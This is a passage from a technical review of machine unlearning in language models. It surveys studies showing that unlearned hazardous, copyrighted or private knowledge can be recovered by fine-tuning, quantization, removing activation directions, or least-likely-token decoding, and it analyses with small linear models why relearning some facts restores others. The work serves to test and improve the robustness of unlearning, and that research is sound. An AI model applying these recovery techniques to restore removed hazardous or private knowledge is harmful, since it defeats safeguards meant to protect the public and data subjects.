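| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The original model scored 5.92.

These ratings are weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's accuracies, because a model that goes from gibberish to fluent biology will gain points even if its details are wrong. The choice of test also matters. Hu and colleagues could easily restore the model's multiple-choice answers after RMU, but could not get it to complete sentences on the subject properly.

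Their test of memorised text is more convincing. They made Llama 2 memorise a passage from a Harry Potter novel, unlearned the passage and then fine-tuned the model on general facts about three of the characters. Its completions moved much closer to the original wording, and some reproduced it verbatim, even though the exact wording can't be worked out from those facts.

Later work weakened the objection that recovery comes from content shared between the training text and the test. On the BLUR benchmark, relearning had worked better when the training text was closer in topic to the forgotten material. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, unequal training may explain much of this pattern, because the larger collections produced more weight updates. When every collection got the same number of updates and was judged by its best result during training, the advantage of related text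 largely disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

A further experiment in the same paper compared how topic and wording affect relearning. The model had to forget ten of TOFU's authors and was tested on their full names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other questions about the same authors did not restore the names, even though those questions included them. Training on questions about other authors' names, worded similarly to the test, restored the forgotten names after a few updates, apparently because similar wording changes the weights in similar directions.

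### Recovery without training

Quantization avoids the question of what the attacker taught the model, because it involves no further training. It stores each weight in fewer bits, usually to make the model fit on a smaller machine. The simplest form rounds every weight $w$ in a group to the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

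where $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.8, four bits give a step of 0.1. Suppose unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. With eight bits the step is 0.00625, which is fine enough to keep them apart.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested whether quantization restores knowledge that models had unlearned through versions of gradient ascent and NPO. They used MUSE, a benchmark in which models forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned with a retain term kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and this rose to 83 per cent after four-bit quantization. In one case, gradient ascent with a retain term left the model with 13 per cent of its knowledge of the novels, and quantization raised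 this to about 89 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the edits. Unlearning benchmarks typically use learning rates of $10^{-5}$ or less to avoid damaging the model, whereas the original training of Llama 3 8B used a peak rate of $3\times10^{-4}$. Larger edits would be more likely to survive the rounding, but they would also disrupt the model more.

Not every method fails in this way. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) repeats the four-bit test on MUSE and reports that all four measures fell for RMU, by between 3 and 11 points. For SimNPO, a variant of NPO, one measure of retained material rose from 0 to 71.

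The type of knowledge may matter too. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They taught these details to a model and then had it unlearn some of them. Quantizing the model afterwards brought back little of the unlearned information.

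However, the details were still in the model. Gradient ascent can push the correct answer to the bottom of the model's ranking, so Hu, Tian and colleagues limited the output to letters and digits and picked the least likely character at each step. This recovered up to 97 per cent of the forgotten postcodes after gradient ascent with a retain term. The method required access to the model's scores for every token, which a user who sees only text does not have.

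It is hard to attribute this result to the test, because one person's postcode reveals nothing about another's and the test involved no training. A model that had never seen the postcodes would be unlikely to rank their characters last. Some of the evidence may come from the unlearning, because gradient ascent trains the model on the answers it is supposed to forget.

RMU hides knowledge in another way. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, compares the original Zephyr-7B with the version that Li and colleagues unlearned with RMU. On hazardous prompts, RMU adds what the note calls "junk" to the model's hidden states. The two models' hidden states start to differ sharply at layer 8, where the RMU model's suddenly become much larger.

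To find the direction of the junk, the investigators averaged each model's hidden states over a set of hazardous prompts and subtracted one average from the other. They found one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity. When they prevented the RMU model from using either, it became coherent again and regained about 71 per cent of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP's biology questions and about 45 per cent of what it had lost on cybersecurity. If the same proportions applied to the scores that Li and colleagues reported, the model would score about 54 per cent on biology, compared with 63.7 originally, and about 35 per cent on cybersecurity, compared with 44.0.

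The note calls the part that did not return "deep" unlearning, meaning only that removing the junk did not restore it. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the same published model on their filtered WMDP questions, most of the lost accuracy came back, so much of this remainder was shallow when measured by how hard it is to restore. The note suggests that RMU may have repurposed neurons the model previously used for hazardous subjects, but its preliminary tests were inconclusive.

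Łucki, Wei and colleagues extended this approach in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). They calculated a direction for each block of the network and removed it while the model was running. They also fine-tuned unlearned models on ten examples from the forget set or 1,000 from the retain set.

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on toxic language, a tendency rather than a body of facts, using Gemma 2B and two sizes of GPT-2. They report that relearning defeated earlier methods, including those that change output probabilities, such as NPO, and those that change hidden states, such as RMU.

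### What changes inside the model

Recent studies have looked inside unlearned models to see what unlearning changed. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compare hidden states before and after unlearning, partly by checking whether their principal components still point the same way. They call forgetting catastrophic if performance collapses on both the forget set and the retain set. Separately, they call it reversible if brief fine-tuning restores accuracy on the forget set almost to its level before unlearning.

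| | Forgotten material returns | Forgotten material stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Other abilities survive** | Reversible and non-catastrophic: the usual result of a single request | Irreversible and non-catastrophic: the goal, with one apparent case |
| **Other abilities collapse** | Reversible and catastrophic: some runs with many requests | Irreversible and catastrophic: other runs with many requests |

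Xu and colleagues first tested unlearning methods on Yi-6B, an open-weight model, using a single request to forget a set of paper abstracts and computer code. All six of their main methods lowered the model's accuracy on this set, which had started at 78.9 per cent. When they then fine-tuned the model once on the same set, accuracy returned to about 77 per cent for two of the methods, a version of gradient ascent and training on random labels. The model's hidden states had stayed largely intact throughout.

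The researchers also gave models a series of up to 100 requests to forget material, as a company might receive over several years. Gradient ascent and random labels could then also ruin the model's general performance. At moderate settings, though, fine-tuning restored both the forgotten material and the other abilities, so a model can stop working almost entirely while retaining what it knew.

Quantization, jailbreaks and worked examples in the prompt did not restore these collapsed models. The knowledge would have looked permanently gone to a tester who tried only quantization, so a failed attack does not prove that knowledge has been removed.

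Xu and colleagues' relearning test is less strict than Deeb and Roger's, however, because it shows the model the forgotten material again. They also tried benign text from the same domain and unrelated text, and both restored the knowledge more slowly. They found one case of precise forgetting that they call "seemingly irreversible".

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a larger set of 19 unlearning methods on private information. They used personal details from the Enron emails, a public archive of a failed company's correspondence, and the birth dates and birthplaces of the authors described in TOFU. The defender knew only some of the details to be removed, often 20 or 50 per cent. Chen and colleagues then tried to recover the details by asking directly, putting examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning.

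Most methods mainly changed the network's last layers and left the middle layers much as they were. Chen and colleagues think this is why fine-tuning recovers the details so easily. RMU resisted this better than methods that change the labels in the training data, but it damaged the model's usefulness more.

Forgetting also spread from the known details to others. The spread correlated with how similar the details' gradients were (0.73) but hardly at all with who had emailed whom (−0.04).

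*PrivUn* also raises doubts about a common privacy test for whether a text was in the training data. A perfect test would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. This test scored 0.436 on the original model and 0.424 on an unlearned one, so it performed worse than chance on both and could not detect the unlearning.

### Does inserted knowledge distort the picture?

Many of these experiments use knowledge that researchers had added to a model shortly before trying to remove it, such as TOFU's fictional authors, the material in the MUSE tests and the invented postcodes. Real targets for unlearning usually come from the model's original training, where a fact may appear in many forms alongside much related text.

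Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then tried to make it unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35 per cent after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. Guessing alone would give about 25 per cent if the original model knew every birthday, so very little had come back with those two methods.

An earlier version of Deeb and Roger's paper reported the opposite, that retraining did recover the information. A few names in the birthday list had accidentally appeared more than once with different dates. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them and repeated the experiment, which reversed the conclusion.

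Deeb and Roger suggest that recovery was low because fine-tuning may change a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. If so, tests on inserted facts overstate how well unlearning would work on facts from the original training. Recovering inserted facts would then be especially strong evidence against a method, because it would have failed at the easier task of removing them. However, they tested only one inserted dataset and leave the general question open.

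The bias may also differ between attacks. Quantization restores a fact only if the rounding removes the unlearning but preserves the fact, which depends on how much learning the fact and unlearning it each changed the weights. The 83 per cent that Zhang and colleagues measured on inserted text may therefore be too high or too low for knowledge from the original training. Deeb and Roger's 88 per cent is better evidence for such knowledge, although most of that evidence comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters.

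## Why relearning some forgotten items brings back others

Deeb and Roger chose facts that give almost no information about one another, yet training a model on some of them brought back others. Researchers saw this effect in the 1980s in networks small enough to analyse by hand.

### Early experiments with small networks

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught 100 associations to a small network with ten inputs, one layer of 100 hidden units and ten outputs. Each association paired two random strings of ten 0s and 1s, so knowing one association didn't help predict another. After the network had learned all 100, they trained it on five new associations without rehearsing the old ones, which damaged its memory of them. They then retrained it on 50 of the original 100. Early in the retraining, the other 50 improved almost as much as the retrained 50.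 The same thing happened when they retrained it on only ten.

They credit Hinton and Sejnowski with first describing the effect, in 1986, though without analysing it. They explain that each association depends on many weights and each weight serves many associations, so retraining on some associations pushes all the weights back towards their old values, which helps restore the other associations.

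Hinton and Plaut calculated the size of the effect in a simpler network with no hidden layer and random noise in its weights. They define transfer from association A to association B as B's improvement after a small step of retraining on A, divided by B's improvement after an equal step of retraining on B itself. Transfer is large when the two inputs overlap and the noise has caused similar errors in the two outputs.

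Two random strings of 0s and 1s each have a 1 in about half their positions, and both have a 1 in the same position about a quarter of the time. The cosine between them is therefore about 0.5. Noise in the weights for these shared 1s affects both outputs, so the two errors also have a correlation of about 0.5. Multiplying the cosine by the correlation gives an expected transfer of 0.25, regardless of the strings' length.

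That is modest for one pair, but it accumulates. When the network retrains on 50 associations out of 100, an unretrained association receives 0.25 from each of the 50. A retrained one receives 1 from its own training and 0.25 from each of the other 49. The ratio of their improvements at the start is

$$\frac{50\times 0.25}{1+49\times 0.25}=0.943$$

With ten retrained associations, the same formula gives 0.77. The advantage fades as retraining continues.

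The result depends on the inputs having something in common. Random inputs with as many −1s as 1s are almost perpendicular in a large network, and the transfer between any two associations shrinks in proportion to the number of inputs. Strings of 0s and 1s avoid this because their average is not zero, which gives them all a shared component.

### Free-lunch learning

In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) proved when this kind of recovery should occur. They consider a linear network with one output and $n$ weights. The network learns two groups of associations, $A_1$ with $n_1$ members and $A_2$ with $n_2$, where $n_1 + n_2 \le n$. Forgetting adds random noise to the weights, with no preferred direction. The network then relearns only $A_2$, and free-lunch learning has occurred if its squared error on $A_1$ falls.

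A network with two weights and one association in each group can be drawn on a plane. Each point is a setting of the two weights, and the settings that give the right answer to an association form a straight line. The network starts where the two lines cross. Forgetting moves it to a random point on a circle around the crossing, and relearning $A_2$ moves it to the nearest point on the $A_2$ line. Averaged over random pairs of associations, the probability that relearning $A_2$ also brings the network closer to the $A_1$ line is 0.68.

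For larger networks, Stone and Jupp prove that free-lunch learning is always more likely than not. If both groups grow in proportion to the number of weights, its probability approaches 1. When the inputs also have no preferred direction, their formula for the expected recovery amounts to

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[E_{\mathrm{before}}-E_{\mathrm{after}}]}{\mathbb{E}[E_{\mathrm{before}}]}=\frac{n_2}{n}$$

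where $E_{\mathrm{before}}$ and $E_{\mathrm{after}}$ are the squared errors on $A_1$ before and after the network relearns $A_2$. The noise is spread evenly over $n$ perpendicular directions, and each relearned association removes it from one of them. A network with 100 weights that relearns 90 associations therefore loses 90 per cent of its expected error on the others. If it had 1,000 weights, it would lose only 9 per cent.

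Hinton and Plaut's effect was strongest early in retraining, but this recovery remains after the network has relearned $A_2$ completely. It also differs from ordinary generalization, in which a network learns a pattern from some examples and applies it to others. Generalization doesn't depend on the original learning, so a network that had never learned the items would show it too. Atkins and Murre (1998) used this difference to separate the two in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*. In networks with hidden units, they found recovery without any generalization, and recovery was greater when retraining moved the weights further back towards their original values.

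Harvey and Stone (1995) reported in *Unicycling Helps Your French* that even learning an unrelated task can cause some recovery of forgotten items. Stone and Jupp prove that learning new associations helps less on average than relearning old ones. Some studies have found evidence of free-lunch learning in people, for example when they relearn part of a scrambled keyboard, but others have not.

However, random noise is a poor explanation for rapid recovery in a large model. By Stone and Jupp's formula, relearning ten associations in a layer with 4,096 inputs would remove only about 0.25 per cent of the error on the rest. If a little training restores much more than that, the inputs or the errors must have more in common than random ones do.

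### Why weight decay prevents recovery

In a second paper, *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008), Stone and Jupp change only how the network forgets. They multiply every weight by the same number $r$ instead of adding noise. If the weights decay towards zero, $r$ is below 1. Relearning $A_2$ now makes the network worse on $A_1$ on average, by an amount proportional to $(1-r)^2$. They call this negative free-lunch learning. Jupp explained in the University of St Andrews' *Forgetting facts* that the difference "lies in the manner of forgetting, not in the manner of learning or relearning".

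Decay gives each association an error along its own answer. If the right answer is $d$, the shrunken network gives $rd$ and needs a correction of $(1-r)d$. Relearning other associations changes the output by an amount unrelated to $d$, so the change is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one. Suppose the error is 1 and the change is 0.5. The squared error becomes 0.25 if the change helps and 2.25 if it hurts, which averages 1.25, up from 1.

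Stone and Jupp simulated a network with 100 inputs that learned 100 associations. After the network decayed, it relearned half of the associations, and the squared error on each of the others rose by about $(1-r)^2$. The error was already about that large after the decay because the answers had a variance of 1, so relearning roughly doubled it.

Weight decay isn't a good way to unlearn, though. It weakens everything the network has learned, including what should be kept, and anyone who knows $r$ can restore the original network exactly by dividing the weights by $r$. The forgetting is therefore as shallow as possible, even though no held-out item recovers during retraining.

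### Four facts in one layer

Noise and decay give different results because they cause different kinds of error. Noise in a weight affects every fact that uses the weight, so facts with overlapping inputs tend to have similar errors. Decay gives each fact its own error, however much the inputs overlap. A layer that holds four facts shows why this matters for unlearning.

The input activation for fact $i$ is $a_i=(2;e_i)$. The 2 is shared by all four facts and might represent their common subject. The private part $e_i$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 in position $i$, which identifies the fact. The dot product of two different inputs is 4, and the dot product of an input with itself is 5. The four answers, $y_1$ to $y_4$, are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the layer stores each answer in the weights from that fact's private input. A retained fact has the same shared part and a fifth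 private input.

After unlearning, an attacker fine-tunes the layer on facts 1 and 2 until it answers both correctly. Stone and Jupp (2007) proved that gradient descent in a linear network ends at the weights closest to the starting weights that fit the training data. The attack therefore makes the smallest weight change that restores the two facts. It remains to work out how this change affects fact 3.

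Suppose unlearning adds $u/2$ to the weights from the shared input, where $u$ is some vector. That input is 2 for every fact, including the retained one, so every output moves by $u$ and unlearning fully disrupts the retained fact.

To repair facts 1 and 2, the attacker has to move both outputs by $-u$. The smallest change that does this is

$$\Delta W=-\tfrac{1}{9}\,u\otimes(a_1+a_2)$$

For fact 1, the dot products are 5 and 4, which add up to 9, so training removes the whole shift. For fact 3, they are 4 and 4, so training removes $8/9$ of the shift. This leaves $u/9$, and the squared error is 81 times smaller than before the attack. Training on one fact would have removed $4/5$ of the shift on the others, and training on three would have removed $12/13$.

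**Separate deletions through the private inputs.** Now suppose unlearning deletes each answer $y_i$ from the weights of its own private input. The output for each of the four facts becomes zero. The retained fact doesn't use any of those inputs, so its output stays the same. To restore $y_1$ and $y_2$, the attacker makes the change

$$\Delta W=\tfrac{1}{9}\big[(5y_1-4y_2)\otimes a_1+(5y_2-4y_1)\otimes a_2\big]$$

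This moves the output for fact 3 to $\tfrac{4}{9}(y_1+y_2)$, which contains none of $y_3$ because $y_3$ is perpendicular to the other two answers. The squared error on fact 3 rises from 1 to about 1.40, as it did after weight decay. But unlike decay, the deletions leave no copy of the answers that an attacker could scale back up. A layer that had never learned the four facts would have the same weights and respond to the attack in the same way. The relative cost of restoration, $\rho$, is 1, and the forgetting is deep.

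**A common shift through the private inputs.** Finally, suppose unlearning adds $u$ to the weights from each of the four private inputs. The outputs for the four facts all move by $u$, as they did with the shared input, but the retained fact doesn't change, so the unlearning looks precise. Facts 1 and 2 still need the same correction as before, so the attacker makes the same change to the weights, and fact 3 again regains $8/9$ of what it lost.

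The attack doesn't reverse this edit. Most of the shift remains in the private weights, and the attacker cancels its effect through the shared input. A side effect is that the attack damages the retained fact, which unlearning had left alone:

| Edit | Retained fact after unlearning | Fact 3 after the attack | Retained fact after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common shift, shared input | Off by $u$ | $8/9$ of the shift repaired | Off by $u/9$ |
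| Separate deletions, private inputs | Correct | None of $y_3$ restored | Off by $\tfrac{4}{9}(y_1+y_2)$ |
| Common shift, private inputs | Correct | $8/9$ of the shift repaired | Off by $-\tfrac{8}{9}u$ |

Relearning some forgotten facts restores others when they all have the same error, whichever weights caused it. The gradient updates depend on the inputs and errors of the facts being retrained, and these can be identical after two very different edits. Confining an edit to private inputs can therefore protect retained knowledge without making the forgetting any deeper. RMU risks this kind of recovery because it pushes the hidden states for all forget-set text towards the same vector.

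An edit made only through the shared input can't delete four separate answers, because it changes every output in the same way. An attacker who has only harmless data could also undo most of the edit, since fine-tuning on two retained facts would repair $8/9$ of the error on all four forgotten ones. The same fine-tuning would change nothing after an edit through the private inputs, because the retained facts would already be correct.

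How far recovery spreads can also depend on where the damage is. In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut (1992) used a network that had learned the meanings of 40 short written words. He removed connections either near the layer that received the letters or within the part that represented meaning. Either kind of damage reduced accuracy to about 20 per cent. He then retrained the network on half of the words and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the untrained words rose to 68 per cent when the damage was in the meaning part, but didn't improve when it was near the letter layer.

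According to Plaut, relearning some words helps recover others more when the words need similar repairs, which in his network depended on where the damage was. In the part that handles meaning, words with similar meanings need similar corrections, so repairing one helps the others. Nearer the letters, the repairs have little in common because similar spellings have to lead to unrelated meanings.

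### Why the common error disappears first

A common error also takes less training to repair. Suppose the attacker has all four facts. The matrix of dot products between their inputs is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}5&4&4&4\\4&5&4&4\\4&4&5&4\\4&4&4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Let $E$ be the vector of errors on the four facts. One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes $E$ to $(I-\eta K)E$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\eta$ is the step size. The matrix $K$ multiplies an error that is the same on every fact, $(1,1,1,1)$, by 17, and a difference between two facts, such as $(1,-1,0,0)$, by 1. These eigenvalues of $K$ determine the speed of relearning. With $\eta=0.01$, one step removes 17 per cent of the common error but only 1 per cent of the differences.

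For a common shift of length 1, the attacker needs 25 such steps to bring the error below 1 per cent of its starting value. A layer that has never learned the facts needs 444 steps, because it must also learn what distinguishes the four answers. For this attacker, $\rho$ is about 0.06, so the forgetting is shallow.

The same eigenvalues affect unlearning, because it also uses gradients. Suppose a developer tries to delete the four answers with a small step that lowers each output's dot product with its own correct answer. The update is $-\alpha\sum_i y_i\otimes a_i$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Because of the shared input, the output for fact 3 loses $5\alpha$ of its own answer and $4\alpha$ of each of the other three. The retained fact's output loses $4\alpha$ of all four answers, so although the developer did not mean to change it, it moves 94 per cent as far as the output for fact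 3.

This update is also easy to reverse. Facts 1 and 2 have each lost $4\alpha$ in the direction of $y_3$, and relearning them restores some of $y_3$ through the shared input. Fact 3 recovers 71 per cent of the loss in its own answer, even though the attacker never trains on it. The developer intended to delete the facts separately, but gradient descent mostly introduced an error that they share.

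These effects are stronger when the shared part is larger. If it were 0.5 instead of 2, the common error would disappear only twice as fast as the differences, and repairing facts 1 and 2 would remove a third of a common shift on fact 3 instead of $8/9$. Applying the argument to language models therefore requires measuring how much their activations for different facts have in common.

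## The argument that shared, high-variance representations make forgetting reversible

Sondej and Yang (2025) measured how much a language model's activations for different facts have in common in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They computed the weight update that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" in Llama 3.2 1B and compared it with the updates for other sentences. The cosine similarity was 0.84 for the capital of Spain but only 0.10 for a fact about what salt contains. Wording also mattered, as a German translation of the Paris sentence scored 0.54 and a Portuguese one 0.04.

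They argue that a model can become less likely to say "Paris" by losing the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the expectation that an answer follows "is". Gradient-based unlearning causes some of each loss. The damage to common words and ideas disrupts other knowledge, and an attacker can easily repair it because almost any training text uses the same words and ideas.

Two later papers, *RepSelect* and the study by Xiao and colleagues, restate this in terms of principal components. Their argument has four premises:

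1. On the forget set, a layer's activations vary mostly along a few directions.
2. Benign text uses those directions too.
3. Unlearning changes mainly those directions.
4. Fine-tuning restores mainly those directions.

Unlearning is then disruptive because it changes what benign text uses, and reversible because it changes what fine-tuning restores.

### Do a few directions hold most of the variance?

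Xiao and colleagues ran a forget set through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the outputs of the MLP blocks in all 32 layers. These blocks process each token separately and seem to hold much of a network's factual knowledge. They report that the first few principal components accounted for the vast majority of the variance. The result was almost the same when they fitted the components to only a quarter of the texts.

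Sondej and colleagues found much less concentration in the inputs to the MLP block in layer 10 of the same model. The table gives their figures for the WMDP biology texts and matched benign texts. The last row follows by subtraction, since the layer has 4,096 input directions.

| Forget-set components | Share of forget variance | Share of retain variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
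| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 301–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |
| 401–4,096 | 35.1% | 72.2% | 0.5 |

The top ten components hold about 80 times as much of the forget variance as ten average directions would, but the top 100 still hold less than half of it. The premise is therefore true of the outputs that Xiao and colleagues measured but too strong for these inputs, which matters because a weight update is built from the inputs. A weaker premise, that the leading directions hold far more than their share of the variance, is true of both the outputs and the inputs and is enough for most of the argument.

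### Does benign text use the same directions?

The top components of the forget set are shared to some extent with benign biology text. The top ten hold 4.5 per cent of the variance on that text, more than 18 times what ten average directions would hold. Sondej and colleagues also passed individual components through the model's output matrix to see which words they favoured. In Llama 3.2 3B, leading components favoured words such as "the", "a", "virus" and "RNA", which ordinary biology texts also use.

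The overlap between the texts depends on the layer. In the first layer of that model, the top ten components accounted for 18.6 per cent of the variance on the forget set, 18.5 per cent on benign biology text and 16.7 per cent on WikiText. In a middle layer, the figures were 27.7, 14.7 and 11.5 per cent.

*RepSelect* overstates the overlap in one number in its main text, which says that the top 50 components account for 36.4 per cent of the retain variance in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's breakdown, shown in the table above, gives 14.4 per cent for the top 100, so the top 50 must hold between 8 and 14 per cent. Treating the number as a share of the variance within the top 400 components, which together hold 27.8 per cent, would make it roughly right for Llama but not for the other model, Qwen 3.5 9B. There, the text gives 30.5 per cent for the top 50, but the top 30 alone already hold 35 per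 cent of the variance within the top 400.

The claim that late components are "forget-specific" is a bigger problem. Sondej and colleagues support it with the falling ratio in the table, but a ratio of 4.3 means the top directions distinguish forget text from benign text better than the late ones do. Beyond the top 400, benign text has about twice the forget set's share of the variance. Some of this results from the method, because principal components fitted to one collection of texts always put as much of that collection's variance as possible at the top.

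Their other measurements are consistent with this. They took the difference between the average hidden states on forget text and benign text, and found that the ten leading components aligned with it more than 20 times as closely as the last ten of the 400 they analysed. Forget text activated the leading components 1.06 to 2.20 times as strongly as benign text did, depending on the model and layer, but activated the late components only 0.33 to 0.88 times as strongly.

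Late components might still be specific in another sense, in that they might distinguish forget items from each other. For example, a leading component might represent that a sentence is about viruses, and a late one might represent which laboratory system it names. Sondej and colleagues list the three forget sentences that most strongly activate each of several components, and the sentences for late components tend to be narrower. This evidence is thin, though. One of the three sentences they list for a late component in Qwen3 8B only classifies a well-known pathogen as a bacterium.

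The distinction affects what the argument implies about disruption. Suppose unlearning adds $w\otimes v_k$ to a layer's weights, where $v_k$ is a component and $w$ is an output vector. This changes the output for an input $a$ by $w\,(v_k\cdot a)$. If the inputs average zero, the mean squared change is $\lVert w\rVert^2$ times the variance of the text along $v_k$. According to the table, an edit of fixed size therefore changes benign outputs about 13 times less in components 301–400 than in the top ten, and forget outputs about 38 times less. If an unlearning method makes its edits in components 301–400 large enough to change forget outputs as much as edits in the top ten would, it will disrupt benign outputs about three times as much.

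Late edits are better only if they cause more forgetting for the same change in output. This is plausible, because moving the outputs for every sentence about viruses in the same direction is an inefficient way to remove one answer, but the variances alone do not show it. Sondej and colleagues now recommend a variant of their method that takes its directions from the retain set, which targets low disruption directly.

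### Does unlearning change mainly the leading directions?

Xiao and colleagues measure this with a change ratio. Let $h_o$ be an activation before unlearning and $h_u$ the same activation afterwards. The share of the change that falls along component $v_k$ is

$$\text{Change ratio}_k=\frac{|\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle|}{\sum_{j}|\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_j\rangle|}$$

After gradient ascent on WMDP's cybersecurity material, most of the change was in the first few components, and the late ones had hardly moved. The pattern was the same for NPO, RMU and MLP breaking, a loss that pushes the outputs of MLP blocks away from their original values. It also held for forget sets of different sizes and for unlearning with LoRA adapters of rank 8 to 64.

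Xu and colleagues' comparison of hidden states before and after unlearning does not test this, because their principal-component measures track only the first two components.

Sondej and colleagues projected each method's weight update onto the top 400 forget-set components and calculated what share of its squared norm fell in the top 50. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 33 to 41 per cent for the baselines, which included NPO, and about 6 per cent for *RepSelect*, which suppresses those directions by design. In Qwen 3.5 9B, it was 50 to 62 per cent for the baselines and a simulated attacker, and about 4 per cent for *RepSelect*.

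These percentages exclude any part of an update that lies outside the 400 components, so the share of the whole update is smaller by an unknown amount. An update spread evenly over the 400 would have 12.5 per cent in the top 50, and the baseline updates have only about three times that. They are less concentrated than the forget activations, for which the top 50 components hold at least half of the variance within the 400.

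Theorem 1 in Xiao and colleagues' paper is meant to explain the concentration. It states that after unlearning,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle^2\big]\;\propto\;\sigma_k^2+O(\tau^2)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the forget variance along $v_k$ and $\tau^2$ is a noise term that they assume to be small. The change ratio uses absolute values rather than squares, so it should follow $\sigma_k$. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, the theorem predicts ten times the change.

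The proof assumes that each training step moves the activations in proportion to the output gradient for one randomly chosen text, and that these gradients vary most in the directions where the activations vary most. For RMU, the gradient is the difference between the activation and the target $c\,u$. The proof treats the target as small noise, but RMU uses the same target for every token and deliberately scales it up. Over $T$ steps, the effect of a constant push grows in proportion to $T$, while the effect of random differences between texts grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. Under the theorem's assumptions, RMU should therefore move activations mainly along $u$. Since $u$ is a random direction, there is no reason to expect it to match the leading components.

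The proof has a similar gap for gradient ascent. It treats the model's prediction errors on the forget set as negligible, although every gradient it analyses is proportional to one of those errors. The measured concentration is good evidence for the premise, but the concentration itself still lacks a convincing explanation.

### How fast does fine-tuning restore each direction?

To measure what relearning restores, Xiao and colleagues define a recovery ratio. If $h_r$ is the activation after a relearning attack, then

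$$\text{Recovery ratio}_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}$$

A value of 1 means the attack fully reversed the change along $v_k$, and 0 means it reversed none of it. The ratio was often above 0.9 for the leading components and much lower for the late ones.

Two features of the measurement make the contrast harder to interpret. Unlearning barely changed the late components, so their ratios divide one small number by another, and a little unrelated drift during fine-tuning could change them a lot. Xiao and colleagues also take the activations from the whole forget set, 80 per cent of which the attacker trains on, so the ratio mostly reflects facts the attacker has seen rather than recovery of held-out facts.

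Linear regression shows why variance should affect speed at all. Let a layer's correct weights be $W_o$, and suppose unlearning has changed them to $W_o+D$. The attacker trains on inputs $a$ whose correct outputs are $W_o a$, using gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\lVert Da\rVert^2$. The gradient is $DM$, where $M=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$. A step of size $\eta$ therefore turns $D$ into $D(I-\eta M)$. If $v_k$ is an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, then after $T$ steps

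$$D_T v_k=(1-\eta\lambda_k)^T D_0 v_k$$

and the attack has removed a fraction

$$R_k=1-(1-\eta\lambda_k)^T\approx 1-e^{-\eta\lambda_k T}$$

of the edit along $v_k$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the mean square of the attacker's inputs along $v_k$, which equals their variance if they average zero.

Suppose $\eta\lambda_k$ is 0.1 for a leading direction and 0.001 for a direction with a hundredth of the variance. After 22 steps, the attack has removed 90 per cent of the edit along the leading direction and 2 per cent along the lower-variance one. Removing 90 per cent of the edit along the lower-variance direction takes 2,302 steps.

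The mean of the activations matters as well as their variance. In the four-fact layer, the shared input is 2 for every fact, so it has no variance, yet the error it carries disappears fastest. A principal component analysis of centred activations would miss this input. Sondej and Yang treat the mean as an extra leading component in their method, as do Xiao and colleagues in theirs. Xiao and colleagues leave it out of their theorems, because there they centre the activations first. The argument therefore needs representations with a large mean square on the attacker's text, which "high-variance" describes imperfectly.

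### Does the theorem about recovery follow?

Xiao and colleagues' Theorem 2 has the same form as the regression result:

$$\text{Recovery ratio}_k\approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r)$$

Here $T_r$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a positive constant. The assumption is that the attacker's text has the same leading directions as the forget set.

Their derivation uses a neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one text changes the model's activations for another. The derivation treats the network as linear for small changes in its weights. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies tangent kernels to unlearning in knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts as relations between vectors. For language models, Xiao and colleagues assume the kernel is roughly $\kappa I$ for every pair of texts, where $\kappa$ is a constant.

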